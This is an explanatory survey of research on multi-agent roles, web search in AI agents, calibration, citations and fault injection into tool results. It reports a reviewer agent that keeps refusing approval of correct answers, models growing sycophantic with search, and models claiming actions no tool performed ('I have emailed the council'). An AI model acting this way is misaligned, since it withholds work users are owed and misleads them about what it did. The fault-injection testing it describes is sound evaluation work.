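A reviewer that can approve answers also controls what happens next. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Division of Labor*, using a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. They used three open models on Omni-MATH (competition problems) and two of the three on SciBench (college science problems).

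In each cycle, the planner, the executor and the reviewer wrote in turn. If the reviewer approved, the scaffold sent the team's answer to an evaluator, another model that had the correct answer. The evaluator replied with a pass, which ended the run, or with a fail and a hint. If the reviewer did not approve, the team started another cycle without any outside information. Each run had at most six cycles. If a team never submitted an answer, the scaffold graded its last one.

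For comparison, the researchers replaced the three role prompts with one shared prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The prompt also included instructions to give the current best answer and a tag showing whether it was ready. They kept the model, the order of the agents, the messages each agent could see, the limit on calls, the evaluator and the grading the same. The third agent's approval still controlled submission, and both teams saw the evaluator's verdict and hint after a fail.

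The role prompts divided the work. In the first cycle on Omni-MATH, all three agents gave their own final answer at most 12.0% of the time with roles, and at least 84.6% of the time without them. Most of the change came from the planner, whose role prompt forbade it to give an answer. But this specialisation did not improve the team's first submitted answer. With gemma-4, 80.2% of first answers were correct with or without roles. Llama-3.3 also did about equally well either way, and gpt-oss did 5 points better without roles.

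The team without roles recovered from mistakes more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and test. The *recovery rate* is the share of runs with a wrong first answer that end with a correct one. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, it was 0.609 without roles and 0.222 with them, and final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

The reviewer's refusals may explain this, because each one left the team without another verdict and hint. In the logs of gemma-4's failed first attempts on Omni-MATH, the team with roles submitted an answer 1.27 times per run, compared with 3.20 times for the team without them. In 84 of 316 runs with roles, the reviewer never approved anything. Its prompt forbade approval right after a fail, but that rule accounts for only 19% of its refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, while the third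 agent in the other team refused 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues think that a model told to criticise may keep looking for flaws.

To test this explanation, they kept the role prompts word for word but had the scaffold submit the answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 Omni-MATH problems with gemma-4, the recovery rate rose from 0.198 to 0.613.

| Team | First answers correct | Recovered after a wrong first answer | Final accuracy | Verdicts per run with a wrong first answer |
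|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, reviewer controls submission | 77.3% | 18 of 91 | 81.8% | 1.44 |
| Roles, scaffold submits every cycle | 76.8% | 57 of 93 | 91.0% | 4.20 |
| No roles | 79.5% | 45 of 82 | 90.8% | 3.34 |

This is good evidence that the submission rule caused much of the gap. The researchers also compared teams with and without roles after equal numbers of verdicts, and the recovery rate was only 0.009 higher with roles. That check is weaker evidence, because a run that ends after a single fail cannot recover in either team. Correcting a flaw in the scoring raised the difference to 0.029.

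Enforcing the roles more strictly did not solve the problem. One version required the planner to use a format with no field for a final answer. Recovery improved, most clearly for Llama-3.3, but 8% to 17% of runs never finished because an agent kept producing invalid messages. Final accuracy fell for gemma-4 and showed no clear change for the other two models.

The experiment favoured frequent submission because the evaluator knew the answer. Each submission could teach the team something, and a pass ended the run before the team could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A search agent normally has no such evaluator, and if an approved answer goes straight to the user, a reluctant reviewer may prevent mistakes. None of the agents in the experiment had a search tool. The main comparison and the forced-submission run were also exploratory additions to the original plan, and the forced-submission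 run was done only once, with one model.

### Several roles on one budget

Each extra role uses more computation, which could explain some of the benefits people attribute to teamwork. In an earlier set of runs by Yang and colleagues, gemma-4 working alone solved 86.9% of the Omni-MATH problems, slightly more than its team with roles, and made fewer than half as many calls. For gpt-oss, the single agent and the team with roles did about equally well.

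Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text of their intermediate reasoning. They tested four models without tools on FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting several facts. The single agent could use all the thinking tokens in one call. In the team with parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each received a quarter of the tokens, and a final call combined their work. Another team split the question into successive steps, and a third had two debaters answer and then criticise each other. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the four models and both tests.

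| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Successive steps | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent did worse only at 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Its average lead over parallel roles and debate nearly disappeared at the largest budgets, and some individual results differed from the averages. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Systems also did not have to use their full budgets, and the researchers could measure Gemini's thinking only approximately.

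Tran and Kiela support the result with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can see, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass to one another. If the agents produce M from C alone, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer and the context, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so a perfect reader of C would do at least as well as a perfect reader of M.

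Real models read imperfectly, so a team can sometimes beat a single agent. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words, the team that worked in successive steps did better than the single agent. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what a search engine returns, the single agent stayed ahead. The argument also assumes that no agent adds information from outside C. If one agent opens a newspaper article that another has not seen, its message can contain such information. The experiment is therefore little evidence about teams whose members search separately.

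### When separate roles are worth having

Using several roles is most useful when the stages of a job need different information and tools. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from public datasets. One agent clarifies the question, for example by replacing "adults" with "individuals aged 18 and older". Another finds a dataset, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth writes the report. Each agent has a shorter, more relevant context than a single agent doing everything would have, and the system can check the work between stages.

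Montazeri and colleagues tested the design with five models and 50 questions. Specialised agents won 97.5% of comparisons even with the strongest model, and removing the dataset or analysis agent caused hundreds of serious failures. But removing an agent also removes its work, so the failures show that some agent has to find the data, but not whether a single agent with the same tools and instructions could do it.

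*Learning What to Retain* (2026) offers more direct evidence for choosing roles carefully. Its system picks a role for each agent according to the state of the task. When the researchers replaced these choices with random ones, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on arithmetic problems and 3.9 points on programming problems. The comparison did not include agents without roles.

Separate roles make the most sense when they give the agents different material to work with. The planner and rater designs on GAIA mostly gave the same model different instructions, and they helped some models but not others.

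### Testing a role prompt by deleting it

A role prompt may also contain other things the agent needs, which are lost when the prompt is deleted. Yang and colleagues showed this with another version of their team without roles. In the original prompts, the evaluator's feedback was inserted into the role instructions. When the researchers deleted the prompts without putting the feedback elsewhere, gemma-4's recovery rate was only 0.051, compared with 0.222 for the team with roles. From this comparison alone, one would conclude that roles help a team recover, but the team without roles did much better once both teams received the feedback.

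A fair test for the reviewer in the search agent could go as follows:

1. List everything that the role prompt supplies besides the role, such as the question, the history, the tool definitions, tool results, feedback and the required form of the reply. Write a neutral prompt that supplies all of it.
2. Keep the model and its settings, the number and order of calls, the tools, the token limits and the stopping rule the same.
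3. Run the versions in the table below on the same questions. Run the full prompt twice, as Liu and Han did with their scaffolds, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Record the first answers, final answers, approvals, refusals, tool calls, formatting errors and tokens. Save the answers that the reviewer rejected and grade them afterwards.

| Version | Reviewer's prompt | What the scaffold does |
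|---|---|---|
| Full role | all three sentences | waits for approval |
| No identity | leaves out "You are a veteran fact-checker" | waits for approval |
| No method | leaves out the instruction to compare dates | waits for approval |
| No decision right | all three sentences | sends the first answer and records the reviewer's verdict |
| No role | a neutral request to continue the work and say whether the answer is ready | waits for approval |

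If an identity seems to help, comparing it with an unsuitable identity of the same length can show whether the choice of identity matters. With Hu and colleagues' reasoning model, a test that only removed the persona would have made it look useful, even though almost any persona had the same effect.

Removing the whole reviewer call is a separate test of whether the call is worth its cost. The two tests can give very different results. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), removing the agent that wrote code lowered a programming team's success by more than 60 points on the study's measure of each agent's contribution, but improving that agent's prompt added only 2 or 3 points.

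To compare two versions, count the questions that only one of them gets right. If there are n such questions and the less successful version wins s of them, the exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven when neither version is really better:

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n, and the formula applies when s is less than half of n. In the forced-submission experiment, 26 problems recovered only when the scaffold submitted every cycle, and 2 recovered only when the reviewer decided whether to submit. With n = 28 and s = 2, p is about 0.000003, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

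The graded rejections matter more than the overall score in deciding whether the reviewer should be able to block answers, because they show how many wrong answers it stopped and how many correct ones it kept from the user. If it stopped the wrong answer, "Ines Falk", but also blocked the correct one, "Tomas Reid", because it could not date the council's page, the builder could take away its power to block answers and let it request one more search instead.

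## Measuring whether web search improves answers

To test fairly whether a search tool improves answers, the tester runs the model on the same questions with the tool (*search-on*) and without it (*search-off*). The settings and prompt stay the same, except that the search-off prompt should state that no tools are available.

Comparing accuracy with and without search shows only the net change. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, search may have corrected ten answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or corrected thirty and spoiled twenty. To tell these cases apart, the tester sorts the questions into four groups: those answered correctly both with and without search, only with search, only without search, and in neither case.

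| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | A: stays right | B: becomes wrong |
| Wrong without search | C: becomes right | D: stays wrong |

The *repair rate* is the share of the bare model's wrong answers that search corrects, C / (C + D). The *damage rate* is the share of the bare model's right answers that search makes wrong, B / (A + B). The net gain in accuracy is (C − B) / (A + B + C + D).

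Some answers would change even if the tester reran the model with nothing altered. A second search-off run shows roughly how many.

### Older facts and recent ones

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) ran this test on four models with their providers' built-in search. The 783 older questions were about facts the models could have learned in training, such as who held an office in a particular year. Each model answered them with and without search and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. With search on, it could choose to search once, twice or not at all.

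Another 288 questions were about current facts that had changed after the models' training, such as who leads a company. The models answered these only with search available, and whenever a model did not search, its answer was wrong. For both sets, a program compared each answer with a list of accepted wordings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
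|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts, no search | 52.3 | 41.4 | 75.5 | 73.1 |
| Older facts, built-in search | 84.6 | 74.7 | 90.7 | 86.8 |
| Recent facts, built-in search | 68.4 | 60.8 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
| – questions with one search | 83.8 | 66.9 | 81.1 | 76.1 |
| – questions with two searches | 68.4 | 12.5 | 69.2 | 26.6 |
| Recent facts, external Google search | 87.8 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 88.1 |

Search helped every model on the older facts, and helped the two smaller models most. On the recent facts, accuracy was lower when a model searched twice. Kale concludes that repeated attempts rarely recover from a failed first search. That may be true, but a model is more likely to search again when a question is hard, so we can't tell from these figures whether the second search did any harm. A fairer test would rerun the same questions with a limit of one search. Haiku's figure of 12.5% comes from only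 eight questions.

The external pipeline in the last row ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarise the titles and excerpts of the top two results, and asked it to answer from the summary. It beat built-in search by 19 to 25 points. Part of the gap comes from the 6% to 12.5% of questions on which the models never used their built-in search. The questions also favoured the pipeline, because Kale had chosen ones whose answers an ordinary web search would show in its first one or two results. The comparison is a good reason to try a simple pipeline on short factual questions, but it is weak evidence about questions that require opening pages or following leads.

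### Working through one model's results

For Claude Haiku 4.5, Kale reports the four outcomes on the older facts:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 | 243 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 | 438 |
| Total | 505 | 176 | 681 |

- Repair rate: 295 / 438 = 67.4%
- Damage rate: 33 / 243 = 13.6%
- Net gain: (295 − 33) / 681 = 38.5 percentage points

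The table covers only the 681 questions on which Haiku searched, leaving out the other 102 of the 783. The overall accuracies of 41.4% and 74.7% correspond to about 324 and 585 right answers out of 783. Subtracting the table's totals leaves about 81 right answers on the 102 omitted questions with search off and 80 with search on, so the number barely changed. Over all 783 questions, the net gain was 33.3 points. This measures the effect of making search available, while the larger gain on the 681 questions measures the effect of searching when Haiku chose to search.

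By the same subtraction, Haiku searched on about 95% of the questions it got wrong without search (438 of 459), but also on 75% of those it got right (243 of 324). It rarely skipped a search it needed, but many of its searches were unnecessary.

The tables for the other three models contain errors, because they conflict with the overall accuracies. GPT-5's table covers 655 questions, of which it got 237 right without search. Even if it had also answered all 128 questions left out of the table correctly, its accuracy without search would be 46.6%, far below the reported 75.5%. Repair and damage rates calculated from those tables are therefore unreliable.

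### Tests in which search did little or made things worse

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the true values from raw data and chose statistics that do not appear in that form in published sources. In a preliminary experiment, four models could search up to five times per question. Estimates made with search were closer to the true value than those made without it in only 39.8% of the paired comparisons.

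With web search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, both statistically significant increases. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but with only 32 questions the drop could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. The experiment used 25 questions from each of four datasets, so it is better evidence that search can make answers less accurate than of how large the effect usually is.

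Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already have strong knowledge. This fits Gemini 3 Pro, whose median error without search was 15.9% of the true value in the larger test. It fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, since its error was 79.6%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.2. A simpler explanation is that no page contained the answer. A model that finds a figure for a different group or year may move its estimate towards that figure.

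*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of requests. It collected 3,077 questions from real conversations with chatbots and divided them into factual questions and analytical ones, which call for comparison, judgement or advice. Three models answered the questions both with search forced on and without search. For the factual questions, an automated fact-checker split each answer into claims, checked them against Google results and gave a score from 0 to 1. Another model checked the answers for other faults. Each cell in the table below gives the result without search, then the result with it.

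| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality score, factual questions | 0.890 → 0.896 | 0.867 → 0.916 | 0.878 → 0.852 |
| Sycophancy, factual questions | 3.6% → 4.4% | 9.7% → 6.7% | 7.6% → 37.5% |
| Sycophancy, analytical questions | 4.2% → 5.9% | 16.2% → 8.4% | 10.3% → 48.5% |
| US assumptions, factual questions | 4.9% → 8.0% | 14.2% → 9.1% | 10.6% → 21.0% |
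| Advice without a needed warning, analytical questions | 20.0% → 17.9% | 19.1% → 11.0% | 24.7% → 26.2% |

Only Gemini's factuality improved significantly. These questions came from ordinary use, unlike those in *Look It Up*, and the models' claims were already mostly accurate, so there was less to correct.

The larger changes were in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). Claude's rate rose about fivefold, while Gemini's fell. Ceron and colleagues write that search generally reduces sycophancy, but their own average across models rises from 9.0% to 19.1%. Their significance test covered only decreases, so it could not detect Claude's increase. The judge also counted empty praise such as "Great question!" as sycophancy, so the increase may partly reflect a change in tone. The researchers checked the judge on only 33 examples of sycophancy, so someone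 should read a sample of Claude's answers before relying on the exact figures.

Search can also cause a model to leave out information it would otherwise include. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with search. When asked about clinical trials, one model stopped mentioning the different phases once search was turned on. A test that checks only a short final answer would miss such omissions.

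### What determines whether search helps

Part of the difference between these results comes from how much the model already knows. If p is its accuracy without search, r the repair rate and d the damage rate, then:

net gain = (1 − p)r − pd

Search improves accuracy only when p, the share of questions the model answers correctly without it, is below r / (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers that search corrects and d is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. With Haiku's rates, this threshold is 83%. A model with the same rates that already answered 90% of the questions correctly would lose about 5.5 points by searching, which is why the same tool can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Stronger models may have different rates. GPT-5 started at 75.5% on the older facts and still gained 15 points.

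How much search helps also depends on whether a page states the answer. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. They consider search most promising for looking up entries in the official list of substances, where each answer is a value in a table. The models were weakest on subjects such as which goods a ship must keep apart, which requires combining several rules. In forecasting, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search consistently helped with questions about sport and the wider economy, but often made no difference or did harm in politics, science and technology. The paper suggests that public web pages may contain more of the relevant information in some fields than in others.

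Even if the right page exists, the model has to find it. In Kale's study, two annotators sorted a sample of wrong answers by the earliest failure that explained them. On the older facts, bad queries caused roughly 50% to 60% of the errors. For example, when asked who led the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. On the recent facts, outdated or otherwise poor sources caused about as many errors as bad queries. Few errors came from failing to use good evidence the model had already found.

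This seems to contradict Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, where the agent often answered wrongly after retrieving the correct answer. The results probably differ because Selvam and Ghosh took their questions from a set chosen to be difficult for search, while Kale selected questions that one good query could answer.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studies what happens after a model searches, using 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. Excluding questions it declined to answer, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with its built-in search. When the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it searched PayPal's website for his name, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The query contained the outdated answer,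 which made outdated pages more likely to come up.

With built-in search, Luna answered from the search excerpts alone in 53.6% of its runs. Luna and six configurations of open models were then given the same saved search results so that they could be compared fairly. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it. Some of this gap may be due to the models themselves, since the weakest one also opened pages least often.

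A more direct test put the right page in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find it among the search results. This reduced the number of outdated sports claims that gemma-4-31b accepted from 14 of 50 to none. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes failed even when the prompt contained the answer. In its internal activations, the new answer was stronger at first, but the old one became stronger in the final layers.

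Part of the problem may be that the question comes before a long series of tool results. In a task where the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each opened page, which corrected 41 of 157 failures. A builder can easily make a scaffold that requires the model to open a page before it answers a question about something that may have changed, and that repeats the question after the page.

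### Searching too often

Some questions can't be answered. A model asked who will be president of the United States in 2075 should say that nobody knows. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about unknown facts, some contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

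On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of replies that correctly withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped by more than 30 points. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly.

The cost rose more consistently. Xie and colleagues measure it in tokens per correct response:

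TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, and declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct. The average cost rose from 382 without search to 765 with it. Most of the accuracy that OpenAI's o4-mini gained from searching came with the first search, and its accuracy peaked at about seven searches. When the researchers allowed more searches, the cost kept rising and the model declined to answer less often. The cost for a version of o4-mini built for long research tasks was about 38,900.

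Models also declined to answer more often when the search results included a statement that the answer was unknown or the premise was false. Most false premises have no web page correcting them, so the system prompt should state that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

### Confidence after a search

A user or a scaffold may rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. This works only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates:

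ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

In *Look It Up*, search made this error larger for all four models on the older facts:

| | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
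| Without search | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With search | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Overconfidence alone can't explain these figures, although Kale interprets them that way. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so even if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer, its error would have been only 0.093. Either the models were also underconfident in some correct answers, or the error figures and accuracy scores cover different sets of questions.

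Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, give clearer evidence of overconfidence, though only for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They compared its confidence on questions it got wrong in every version of the test, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. On general-knowledge questions from the Natural Questions dataset, its average confidence in those wrong answers was 0.879 without search, 0.901 with search and 0.948 after training to use search. A tool for running code had the opposite effect in mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME contest, the model's confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.968 without the tool to 0.915 with it, and to 0.868 after training. A program that crashes or prints an impossible number may help the model detect a mistake, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

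*TimeSeek*, however, cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. A builder who uses confidence to decide which answers need checking should set the threshold from runs with search enabled, because a threshold chosen without search may let too many errors through.

### Checking whether citations support the answer

A citation lets a reader check an answer, but only if the source supports it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, to ten models with search. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o mini compare each citing sentence with its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed this comparison, usually because the page did not contain the claim. By a separate measure, 27.1% of the citations pointed to an unsuitable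 type of source, such as a personal blog cited for medical advice.

The suitability of sources and the accuracy with which a model reports them need to be checked separately, because the models that cited the most suitable sources were often not the ones that reported them most accurately. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations failed when compared with the cited page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

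Walters and colleagues found far fewer bad citations, between 1.0% and 9.4% of graded answers depending on the model, but they asked simpler questions and used a narrower definition. They counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted the answer, while Seo and colleagues also counted citations to pages that didn't contain the claim.

Checking for contradictions is still useful because they often reveal an outdated answer. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. In the small search agent, an extra model call that compares the answer with the text of the cited page would catch many of these mistakes. It would miss "Ines Falk" because the council's old page names her as mayor.

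### When search should be on, optional or off

These results suggest setting search according to the type of question.

| Setting | Use it when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On: require at least one search | the answer may have changed since training, or the user needs a source | Models that could choose skipped search on 6% to 12.5% of recent questions and got every one of those wrong. |
| Optional: let the model decide, with a low limit | the facts are stable but the model may not know them all | Haiku searched on about 95% of the older questions it would otherwise have got wrong. |
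| Off | the prompt already contains everything needed, or no page is likely to state the answer | Search adds cost and can lead the model to a figure for something else. |

The question "Who is the mayor of Calder Quay?" belongs in the first row, and the agent should open a page before answering it. "Who was the mayor in 1996?" belongs in the second row. A request to calculate the average age of the town's mayors from a list in the prompt belongs in the third row, where a calculator or code tool would be more useful than a search engine.

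A builder can check these settings with a paired test on real questions, including some that have no answer, and should count the four outcomes separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. If a newly wrong answer does k times as much harm as a corrected answer does good, search is worthwhile, before counting its cost, when the number of corrected answers (C) is greater than k times the number of newly wrong ones (B). With search, Haiku corrected 295 answers and got 33 newly wrong, so search was worthwhile for any k below about 9. Its 738 searches cost $7.38 at the listed price of one cent each, or about 2.8 cents per net right answer gained.

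## Testing wrong, empty and missing tool results

An agent can send a good query and get back a false statement or nothing usable. It may also need a tool that its scaffold doesn't have. These faults occur unpredictably in ordinary use, so testers introduce them deliberately. Every tool result passes through the scaffold, which can alter it before the model reads it, so the tester knows exactly what went wrong. Ordinary search errors, calls with wrong arguments and results reported without any tool call are different problems, because the model makes the first mistake in those cases.

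*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) classifies the answers that models write after a tool call as correct or as one of four kinds of error. Suppose a user asks who the mayor of Calder Quay is and when the mayor's term began, and the agent has retrieved an article that names Tomas Reid and gives the date as April 2026. The last column shows how often each error occurred among 2,155 faulty answers from four fairly small open models.

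| Error | What the answer does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | omits something the question required | "Tomas Reid." | 32.7% |
| Overgeneration | adds something the tool result doesn't support | "Reid, a former teacher, took office in April 2026." | 29.8% |
| Missing tool | refers to an action that no available tool can perform | "I have emailed the council to confirm this." | 23.3% |
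| Answer mismatch | contradicts the tool result | "Reid took office in May 2026." | 14.2% |

All four classes depend on how the answer compares with the tool result, not on whether the answer is true. An agent that faithfully repeated a false article would therefore be classed as correct, so testing false results requires a separate measure.

| Planted fault | Good response | Bad response | ToolHACE class of the bad response |
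|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | reject it or warn the user | repeat it as fact | correct |
| Empty result | report that the search failed | invent a value | overgeneration |
| Missing tool | state that no suitable tool exists | pretend to have used one | missing tool |

### Planting false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with falsified results from three tools. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, such as GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and gpt-oss-120b.

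For web search, they used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how quickly the answers change. The agent wrote its own queries, and another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer chosen in advance. They used three kinds of false answer. A plausible answer had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. An unrelated answer, such as "11", belonged to a different question. The third kind was an invented name or an absurd number.

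The second tool was a sub-agent that summarised documents. The main agent had to report on papers and novels using only the sub-agent's five-sentence summaries. In one version, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one, for example that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In another, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

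The third tool ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems. The scaffold replaced every number o in the program's output with:

o′ = ±(o × r) or ±(o ÷ r), where r = 1 + p/100

The value of p was between 1 and 100 for small errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. The scaffold also reversed the sign in half the problems.

Yang and colleagues report two rates:

adoption rate = runs that repeat the false content in the final answer / runs in which the false content reached the agent

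The *override rate* is the same fraction, counted only on questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the tool. The table shows average percentages across the 14 models.

| | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Plausible answer, replaced claim or small error: adoption | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| – override | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
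| Unrelated answer, added claim or large error: adoption | 12.6 | 27.3 | 24.5 |
| – override | 6.6 | 19.9 | 22.7 |

With search, the models adopted invented answers 36.9% of the time, three times as often as unrelated ones, perhaps because a made-up name fits a question that asks for a name. Across models, adoption of plausible search errors ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, and adoption of small code errors ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

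### Why adoption alone does not prove overreliance

People give a model tools so that it can report things it doesn't know. If every search result names the wrong mayor of a town the model has never heard of, repeating the name is a reasonable thing to do. A model that trusts its tools will adopt false results and may still be better off overall. Let a be its accuracy when the results are correct, b its accuracy without the tool, and f its accuracy when the results are false. Using the tool pays as long as the share of false results stays below:

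w = (a − b) / (a − f)

Six of the models averaged 94.2% with correct search results and about 52.7% without search. They adopted 75.4% of plausible false answers, so f was at most 24.6%, which puts the threshold w between 44% and 60%. The true threshold is probably lower, because the researchers edited the "correct" results to ensure they contained the right answer. Even so, search would have to return wrong results very often before these models did better without it.

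The override rate is better evidence of overreliance, since the model has shown that it can produce the right answer alone. But Python almost never gets arithmetic wrong, so a model that prefers Python's figure to its own is usually right to do so. Accepting a false output is harder to excuse when the error is easy to see. On problems the models could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of the false outputs that kept the right sign and 15.5% of those that reversed it. They adopted 13.0% of false outputs on addition problems and 57.7% on logarithms. Most models therefore catch obvious errors, although GPT-5.4 nano accepted 44.4% of the outputs with the wrong sign.

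Search is a clearer case, with an override rate of 53.9% on facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading falsified results. However, the scaffold also falsified follow-up searches, so the agents never found a page that gave the correct answer.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) recommends comparing an agent that receives misleading tool results with a matched agent that receives no evidence about the task, which avoids some of these difficulties. Corrupting tool results nearly always lowers scores, but if the misled agent scores below the matched one, the tool results were worse than no evidence. This happened when the misleading results persisted.

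### Larger models and longer tasks

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ran four frontier models on 90 of the search questions, with plausible false answers.

| | Adoption | Override | Questions on which the false answer reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 100% |

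These override rates are lower than the 14-model average but far from zero. They are based on a single run without the tool and on small samples. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, so we can't rank the four models from this table.

The researchers also tried more realistic tasks. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that need several facts from the web, and 91.9% on questions about long documents, where a sub-agent read the text and wrote a report. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions had four options and the models hadn't read the documents, so some of the answers counted as known were lucky guesses. Random guessing would give the right answer in at least two of three runs on about 16% of such questions.

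Other studies disagree about whether capability helps. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted wrong results less often, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the reverse for agents that could consult a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to other items. Stronger language models deferred to it more completely, even when they had better alternatives. In *ToolGate* (2026), which tested agents that look at images, a wrong tool output overturned a correct answer in only 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Another model assigned the labels, and two labelling runs disagreed on 35% of cases.

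How long a fault lasts also affects how well agents recover from it. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents wrong numbers, labels, table structures and search results, which lowered task success by 26 to 39 points. Retrying helped when the tool was wrong only once, but when it was wrong every time, agents checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. Testers should plant both kinds of fault, because a test with only one-off errors will overstate the reliability of any agent that retries.

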